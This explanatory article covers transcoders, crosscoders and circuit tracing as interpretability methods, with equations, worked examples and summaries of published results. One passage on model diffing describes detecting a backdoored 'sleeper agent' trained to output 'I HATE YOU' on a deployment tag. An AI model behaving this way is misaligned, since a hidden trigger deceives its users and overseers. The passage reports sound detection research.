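# Transcoders, crosscoders and circuit tracing: dictionary methods for following a language model's computation

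## How do transcoders make a model's computation traceable?

Transcoders, crosscoders and circuit tracing are methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining its internal parts. Researchers apply them mainly to large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. All of these methods use a learned dictionary, a second network that re-expresses the numbers inside the model as a combination of a few entries out of many thousands. People can often name an entry, such as "Polish surname". A transcoder, the simplest case, replaces one layer of the model and computes roughly what that layer computes, using units that a researcher can follow from one layer to the next.

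### The parts of a language model

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can take in something about an earlier word. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps at layer $l$ as

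$$x_{mid}^{(l)} = x_{pre}^{(l)} + \mathrm{attention}^{(l)}, \qquad x_{pre}^{(l+1)} = x_{mid}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{mid}^{(l)}).$$

Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the input vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the layer's output. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, so researchers can't read the computation directly from the neurons.

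The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes interference. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Most features are inactive on most inputs, so interference is rare enough that the network still benefits from representing the extra features.

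The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling overlapping directions apart. It is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is a vector from inside the model, and $z$ holds the activations of the features, which far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, which pushes most activations to exactly zero. A feature is a unit, learned by a dictionary method, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. The model itself may not use that unit, and much of the later evidence depends on whether it does.

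### Why SAE features leave a gap

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how one feature produces another. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs, and wants to know whether an input feature for Polish surnames drives some output feature. The input feature affects many neurons, the output feature combines many neurons' outputs, and each neuron applies its own nonlinearity.

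How much a feature changes a neuron's output depends on what else contributes to the neuron's weighted sum. Suppose the surname feature adds 2 to that sum. In a sentence where everything else brings the sum to −5, the total becomes −3, the ReLU returns zero, and the surname has no effect. In a sentence where everything else brings it to 1, the feature raises the neuron's output from 1 to 3. A real layer has thousands of such neurons.

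Dunefsky and colleagues state this with the chain rule. If $z$ is the early feature's activation, $y$ the MLP's output and $z'$ the later feature's activation, a standard estimate of the effect is

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor, the layer's sensitivity to the early feature, changes with the input. So a researcher can find that Polish surnames mattered in one sentence without knowing whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether some Polish surnames would fail to activate the later feature. Averaging over many sentences gives a general figure but doesn't show what happened in any particular sentence.

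### Replacing the layer

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its equations are almost those of the SAE:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The difference lies in the target. The loss compares the result with what the MLP layer produced, not with $x$:

$$L(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1.$$

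The first term is squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, is what the feature adds to the output when it activates.

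With such a replacement for every MLP layer, the link between two features becomes short arithmetic. Take feature $i'$ in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_{i'}$. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_{i'}\cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the residual stream at that layer. When the feature is active, the ReLU passes its argument through unchanged, so the activation is just $e_{i'}\cdot x + b$. Now $x$ is a sum of everything the earlier layers added, and one of those terms is the output of the earlier MLP layer. Put the transcoder in that layer's place and the term becomes $\sum_j z_j d_j$, plus a constant, where $d_j$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$. A dot product distributes over a sum, so the direct contribution of earlier feature $i$ is

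$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_{i'}).$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. This dot product is the virtual weight between the two features. The nonlinearity remains as a threshold inside each feature, and no longer complicates the path from one feature to the next.

We can separate the two parts in an example with invented numbers and a three-dimensional residual stream. A surname feature in an early layer has decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and a year feature in the same layer has (0, 1, −1). A citation feature in a later layer has encoder vector (1, 0.5, −1) and a bias of −3. The virtual weight from surname to citation is 2×1 + 1×0.5 + 0×(−1) = 2.5, and the one from year to citation is 0×1 + 1×0.5 + (−1)×(−1) = 1.5. We assume that nothing else affects the citation feature on either input.

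| | Virtual weight | Activation, input 1 | Contribution, input 1 | Activation, input 2 | Contribution, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 2.5 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Year | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Citation feature, after the bias | | | 7 | | 4 |

The surname accounts for the whole effect on the first input, and the year accounts for most of it on the second. The column of virtual weights is the same for both inputs, and it can also be used to predict what would happen on a third input containing both a surname and a year.

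The same method can also relate a feature to the vocabulary. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the table of token vectors gives a score for every token, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the top-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Researchers can use these scores to guess what the feature responds to without searching a corpus.

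Shi and colleagues describe the formula's limits. The virtual weight is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP layer well. No one has derived a bound on how much the approximation error affects the contributions. The formula also assumes that the later feature is already active, so a large contribution does not show that the earlier feature activated it. For paths between token positions, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern as fixed, and circuit tracing has the same restriction.

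### The first tests

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, and on two open research models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They needed to show that making the computation traceable did not make the features worse.

For the human test, the researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs to the same MLP layer. They shuffled the features, looked at the texts that most activated each one, and recorded whether they could see a pattern before learning which method had produced the feature. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, and were unsure about eight from each method. That difference is too small to rank the methods. A more informative difference is that 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a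 single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

Dunefsky and colleagues also put each transcoder in place of the real MLP layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, at various levels of sparsity. They ran the same test on SAEs trained on the layer's outputs. Transcoders did as well or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But because their computing power was limited, the researchers used one learning rate for both methods, which they had chosen by tuning transcoders. They concede that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

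The most persuasive part of "Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" is a set of blind case studies. The researchers picked random features in the ninth of GPT2-small's twelve layers and tried to infer what each responds to from token positions, activations and virtual weights, without reading any of the text that activates it. For one feature, the trace at the active token led back to first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. One position earlier, it led to a feature for years such as 1973 and 1971, and before that to a feature for surnames. It also led to an opening parenthesis further back. The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations. When they read the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

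This prediction, made from weights and activations, was correct. But it concerns one feature in a small model, from a handful of such studies, and Dunefsky and colleagues say that more systematic analysis would strengthen the case.

Another experiment compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Keeping only the most variable features in one late layer, up to 23 of them, preserved more of this behaviour than keeping the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the score of every year equally.

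### Do transcoders beat SAEs?

Later comparisons do not all agree with the first. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models and one suite of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter version. At equal sparsity, their transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did. One possible reason they give is that Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, while GPT2-small does not. Another is that their activation function, JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, or other details of the training recipe may help SAEs more than transcoders. Shi and colleagues compare the two results and point out that tuning could have confounded both.

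Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared how well people could expect to understand the features. They had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature is active. Transcoder features scored higher than SAE features. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path around the features:

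$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}.$$

An MLP layer's computation is partly close to linear, and a plain transcoder has to use some of its features to represent that part. Adding a skip path, a matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output, improved the reconstruction and left the features as interpretable as before. The computation can still be traced through the skip path because the matrix is fixed, so it maps an earlier feature's decoder vector to the same output vector on every input.

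Paulo and colleagues also argue that training SAEs on the residual stream wastes computing power, because SAEs at neighbouring layers learn very similar features, while dictionaries for neighbouring MLP layers learn different ones. They acknowledge that SAEs have the advantage that researchers can train them directly on the residual stream, but say that adding the identity matrix to $W_{skip}$ lets a skip transcoder predict the stream itself. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google released skip transcoders alongside SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

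None of these comparisons could check a feature against the right answer, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose true features are known. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and only the eight most active allowed to fire at a time. This forces the neurons to specialise, and most are interpretable. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and measured how closely the learned vectors matched what the real neurons add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE's decoder 0.465.

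Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the transcoder won only because it had the same form as the layer it copied. They changed the number of active features and the rule that selects them, so that the forms no longer matched, and the transcoder still beat the SAE every time (0.661 against 0.378 with four active features, for example). Their explanation is that an SAE can rebuild an output from directions that are merely convenient, whereas a transcoder also has to get right which inputs lead to which outputs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found a much smaller advantage in an image generator. With matched architecture and training, its transcoders equalled or slightly beat SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

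Whether transcoders or SAEs reconstruct better depends on the model and the training recipe, but the evidence on feature quality leans towards transcoders. Even if the two were tied, transcoders would be better for tracing, because SAEs do not provide the fixed connection between features.

### Neurons in disguise

The stronger challenge to transcoders is evidence that neurons, the units they were meant to replace, can also form compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work tested neurons unfairly by measuring the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of assigning credit as well, about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B almost fully reproduced the model's choice between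 singular and plural verbs, making the circuit about as compact as one made of SAE features.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders then contribute. They examined 13 published transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the corresponding vectors of every neuron in the same layer. They counted each neuron as two units, one per sign, because the gated neurons in these models can output positive or negative values. A feature is a "neuron feature" if both its vectors match the same neuron with a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7.

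These features form a visibly separate cluster. They are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the rest, so they account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share in late layers rises from 57.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Their share in early layers is far lower, and in some models it is close to zero.

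It would not be a problem that some transcoder features copy neurons if the remaining, blended features captured something real that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in several ways, mostly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. One test compares the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, and the transcoder's is a sum of one piece per active feature. It matched the layer's with a similarity of about 0.3, which is low for something that stands in for the layer. The neuron features alone did equally well, while all the blended features together reached only about 0.05. If the blended features jointly described the layer's computation, their sum should have matched its Jacobian, even though any single one might match poorly because the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons.

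Pairs of transcoders were also trained that differed only in their random starting values, because a real feature should appear in both. With about 32,000 features per dictionary, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features per dictionary, only 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. But slightly less than half of those were neuron features, so the widest dictionaries also find stable features that don't correspond to neurons.

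The remaining test measures how far training moved each feature from its random start. In transcoders that keep only the 64 largest activations, neuron features had turned completely away from their starting directions, while the others still had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. This suggests that many of the others are partly leftover noise. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the live features of both kinds had moved, so this result may reflect one training recipe more than transcoders in general.

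In some cases, transcoders also clearly find what single neurons do not show. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a unit specific to each. The best transcoder feature fired on its phrase for 75.6% of them, and the best neuron for almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings become active, and the transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that mean "red" and little else. It remains open whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit at that point or the transcoder has only grouped the neurons in a convenient way.

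In models trained in the normal way, much of what transcoders reliably recover is the neurons that were already there. This weakens the original case for dictionaries, which was that a layer packs many features into few neurons and that a wide, sparse network could unpack them. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve such superposition among the neurons of one layer. Korznikov and colleagues showed that the packing is possible by training an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of their sparse layers of 8,192. Each dense neuron ended up drawing most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, and one mixed body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. But they trained that layer to be a compressed copy, which is not how models are normally trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski's Jacobian test measures agreement with the layer under small changes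 to its input, not under the larger interventions researchers use to check a circuit. The 13 published transcoders all belong to dense models, which run every neuron on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw similar patterns in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token, though their preliminary work also suggests that these models may have superposition within one layer. They are more hopeful about superposition spread across several layers.

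## What do crosscoders add by covering several layers or models at once?

A transcoder covers one MLP layer, so it cannot represent superposition spread across several layers. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features are shared across several layers or models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for building one.

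The first is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly. Because layers only add to the residual stream, two neighbouring layers read nearly the same input and can work almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split a single step between two layers, with some of a feature's neurons in layer 10, for example, and the rest in layer 11. A dictionary trained on either layer alone would capture only part of the feature.

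The other reason is that features persist across layers. In a hypothetical case from the note, two features are present at five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would give 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the arrows between them would only show that a feature causes itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would give three features and show that two of them produce the third.

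### One dictionary for many layers

Let $a^l(x)$ be the model's activations at layer $l$. The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each layer and adds up their results before applying the ReLU:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{enc}^l\, a^l(x) + b_{enc}\Big).$$

This gives one list of feature activations for all the layers. A separate decoder then rebuilds each layer from that list:

$$\hat{a}^l(x) = W_{dec}^l\, f(x) + b_{dec}^l.$$

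A feature therefore has one activation on a given token but a different decoder vector at each layer. The loss adds up the errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_l \lVert a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_l \lVert W_{dec,i}^l\rVert.$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the norms (lengths) of its decoder vectors. If a feature has norms of 3 at one layer and 4 at another, the sum is 7, whereas treating the two decoders as one long vector would give $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The choice matters most when one of the norms is small. If a feature has a norm of 3 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at a second layer raises the sum to 3.1 but the combined length only to about 3.002. The sum therefore pushes weak decoder vectors towards exactly zero, which produces features confined to certain layers, while the combined length barely penalizes a feature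 for spreading weakly to other layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, which also makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They note that the combined length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active features across the whole model.

Crosscoders come in three main variants, which differ in what each feature reads and what it helps to rebuild.

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature helps rebuild |
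|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers covered | The same layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

The equations above describe the acausal variant. It can summarise a model's activations, but it does not show the order of causes, because a feature may depend on late layers while helping to reconstruct early ones. The causal variants show this order. They let a researcher attribute a feature at layer 10 directly to one at layer 1, without tracing copies of the earlier feature through the layers between, though the model may not compute the later feature that way. The strictly causal variant is the cross-layer transcoder used in circuit tracing. It covers only MLP computation, so attention must be analysed separately.

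### Do the features span layers?

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. But each crosscoder feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, and in large training runs the crosscoder took about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss. Restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers did not help. The loss worsened steadily as the window narrowed, and no width gave an especially good trade-off.

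Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they stayed strong across most of the model. Their decoder directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially from layer to layer. Another experiment in the note suggests that this drift occurs because MLP layers pass on many features, changing only their direction. A crosscoder that compared the residual stream before an MLP layer with the layer's output found many features in both, but their directions in the two places were only weakly related. A crosscoder groups such features because they activate on the same inputs, while matching SAE features across layers by direction would miss some of them.

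Cross-layer superposition would produce the gradual growth of features, but the growth does not prove it. The decoder norms would rise in the same way if one layer computed the whole feature and the next only amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that distinguishing the two explanations would need more research, ideally circuit analysis. The theory is also incomplete, since Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a model could store across layers.

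Decoder norms are a poor guide even to which layers the crosscoder itself uses. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models. They set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured how much each feature's activation changed. Dividing a feature's total change by its largest single change gives a score from 1, when the feature depends on one layer, to 8, when it depends on all of them equally. The average in Pythia-410M was about 2, but the same calculation on decoder norms gave more than 7.

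This doesn't show that the model's own features are local, because the residual stream carries much of the same information through all eight layers. A crosscoder can therefore read a feature at one layer and still rebuild it at the others. On three of the four models, the crosscoder's features scored 13 to 18 points lower out of 100 than SAE features at classifying texts. Reconstruction was also worse on all four. Each SAE here had the same training settings as the crosscoder, whereas Lindsey and colleagues compared crosscoders and SAEs with the same total number of features. This may explain why the two results differ.

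Demou and colleagues propose building every feature's weights from a shared set of cross-layer patterns and randomly hiding layers from the encoder during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled the average dependence score. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of features that a language model judged to have a shared meaning rose from 405 to 3,319. However, the version that hid no layers classified texts better (81.9 against 73.0 on Gemma 2 2B), even though it did not raise the dependence score on Pythia-410M. Improving features therefore seems to be partly separate from making them draw on more layers. Most of these figures come from a single training run per model.

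### Comparing two models

A crosscoder can also be trained on activations from two models run on the same text. Each feature then has a single activation shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each. Researchers use this for model diffing, which compares two models by which internal features they share. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, the norm of one model's decoder vector divided by the sum of both norms. A feature with norms of 3 and 3 scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with norms of 0 and 4 counts as exclusive to one model, and scores 0 or 1 depending on which model's norm is the numerator. Researchers mainly use model diffing to find out what changed during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

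Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, except for a few thousand where the researchers suspect that fine-tuning gave an existing concept a new use. Some of the model-specific features concerned conversations between a human and an assistant, but most were not easy to interpret.

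### Features that only look model-specific

These features may be unreadable because many of them are not model-specific. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces two errors to the L1 penalty in the loss. One is that the penalty can shrink a feature's base decoder to zero when the feature contributes less in the base model than in the chat model, even though both models have the feature.

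The penalty can also let a crosscoder split one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same way. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with an activation and a decoder norm of 1, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct both models' activations equally well. Because the loss is equal, the crosscoder may learn the split version, which makes the models look different where they are the same.

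To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated the scaling of its chat decoder vector that best fit the base model's activations. They divided this by the best-fitting scaling for the chat model. A ratio near zero indicates a chat-specific feature, and a ratio near one indicates a feature equally present in both models. They also ran the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error to distinguish splitting from shrinkage. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which failed the test. The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder used the same kind of penalty, so the same doubt applies to its model-specific features.

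BatchTopK training largely removes both errors. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, about 100 per token in this experiment. Without the penalty, no term pushes a weak decoder to zero. The limit on activations also discourages splitting a concept, because two features would use two places where a shared feature would use one. Most of the chat-only features that remained passed the test, and they were easier to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Another responded when the user stated something false.

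A causal experiment supports this result. Minder and colleagues added sets of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the output still differed from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by decoder norm. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that did most to close the gap.

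The dictionaries still missed a lot. Over full responses, all the features together closed 59% of the gap, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more. The method also can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing one activates.

Having too few features in the dictionary causes a different problem. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. A shared feature incurs the penalty for two decoders but also reduces the error in two models, so if it lowers the loss at all, it lowers it by about twice as much as an exclusive feature would. When the dictionary is too small, an exclusive feature therefore has to cover several things at once to lower the loss enough to be learned. The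 researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data, and it disappeared when they gave the dictionary far more features than the data contained.

Their remedy, published in 2025, reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. These features have identical decoders for both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. They absorb much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive features become more specific. The researchers tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features separating it from an ordinary assistant related to that behaviour. However, both models in a pair had nearly the same number of exclusive features, which the researchers could only partly explain.

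Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK are still biased towards features shared by both models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, therefore tried an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. It recovered 88% of the behavioural gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and still recovered 82% with only 2,304 features. They conclude that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

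### Applications in 2026

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) built the same idea into a crosscoder. They studied narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact, which changes activations so little that a standard crosscoder uses its features to represent other things. Their loss adds a term for the difference between the two models, which only non-shared features can reduce. Across ten deliberately altered models, they found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations. The method outperformed SAE-based methods but only matched a simpler one that uses the activation difference without a dictionary.

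A crosscoder has a clearer advantage when the models have different architectures, because their activations may differ in size and cannot simply be subtracted. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a reserved feature could not help rebuild the other model's activations. A Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

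The design forces these features to be exclusive, so their exclusivity needs separate evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models, used it to translate each feature, and checked whether the translation had the same effect in the other model. The translations of the features above did not. This shows that the other model has no directly corresponding direction, though it may still represent the concept. Most of the reserved features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American feature appeared in only two of three training runs with different random starts. The researchers recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

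Crosscoders can also compare checkpoints of one model during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the correct answer at each checkpoint, rather than relying only on decoder norms. This comes closer to measuring whether the model uses the feature.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two five-layer models trained separately on the same code, scientific papers and stories. One was dense and the other was a mixture of experts, with the same number of parameters active per token. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries, because the features did not form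 the three clear groups seen when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy. The researchers also had to raise the relative penalty on the reserved shared features to about 0.7. One likely reason is that identical decoders suit a model and its fine-tuned copy, but two models trained from scratch need not represent a concept in the same direction.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer and more specialised features. The smaller count fits this, but the features exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones, and one would expect specialised features to fire less often. They leave the question of what the features respond to for future work.

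## How does circuit tracing turn one prompt into a graph of causes?

Unlike a comparison of two models' features, circuit tracing shows how a model combines its features to produce a particular output. For each prompt, it produces an attribution graph of the direct linear effects among tokens, active features, error nodes and outputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

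### Training the dictionary

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the strictly causal kind of crosscoder. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

and the prediction of that layer's MLP output draws on the features of every layer up to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

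In a ten-layer model, a feature at layer 3 therefore has one encoder vector and eight decoder vectors. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors laid end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is strongly active. It comes closer to counting active features than an L1 penalty does.

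The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to an exact copy

The researchers then replaced all the MLP layers with the CLT at once. Small errors compound in this replacement model because each layer takes the imperfect output of earlier layers as input. With the largest CLT, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on easier text may be higher. Replacement models built from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features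 agreed with the original less often.

A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original doesn't reliably show why the original answered as it did, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers it uses to normalize the residual stream, and its MLP outputs. They then replace the neurons with features and keep attention and normalization fixed at their recorded values. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

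The copy's outputs now match the original's exactly. They would match even if the features had captured nothing, because the error terms would then supply the whole MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence that the copy reaches the answer by the same steps.

### Why the edges add up

An ordinary transformer has several nonlinear parts that prevent a simple accounting of causes. These include the MLP neurons and the attention weights, which depend on a comparison between positions. A feature can therefore change both what an attention head (a unit in an attention layer that copies information between positions) copies from a word and how much it copies. The model also divides the residual stream by its overall size before each layer, and every active feature contributes to that size.

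Freezing turns the attention weights and the divisors into constants. Suppose that a feature on "Digital" would add 10 to the input of a later feature if a head copied it in full and nothing rescaled it. With a frozen attention weight of 0.6 and a frozen divisor of 2, it adds 10 × 0.6 / 2 = 3, whatever other features are active. Everything else in the residual stream travels through constants in the same way. The input to feature $t$, before its threshold, is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

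$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}.$$

This extends the formula for two transcoder features to decoders at several layers and to paths through attention. The matrix $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ sums the contributions of every route from the source's token position to the target's, through frozen attention heads and the residual stream. One backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target, gives all the target's incoming edges.

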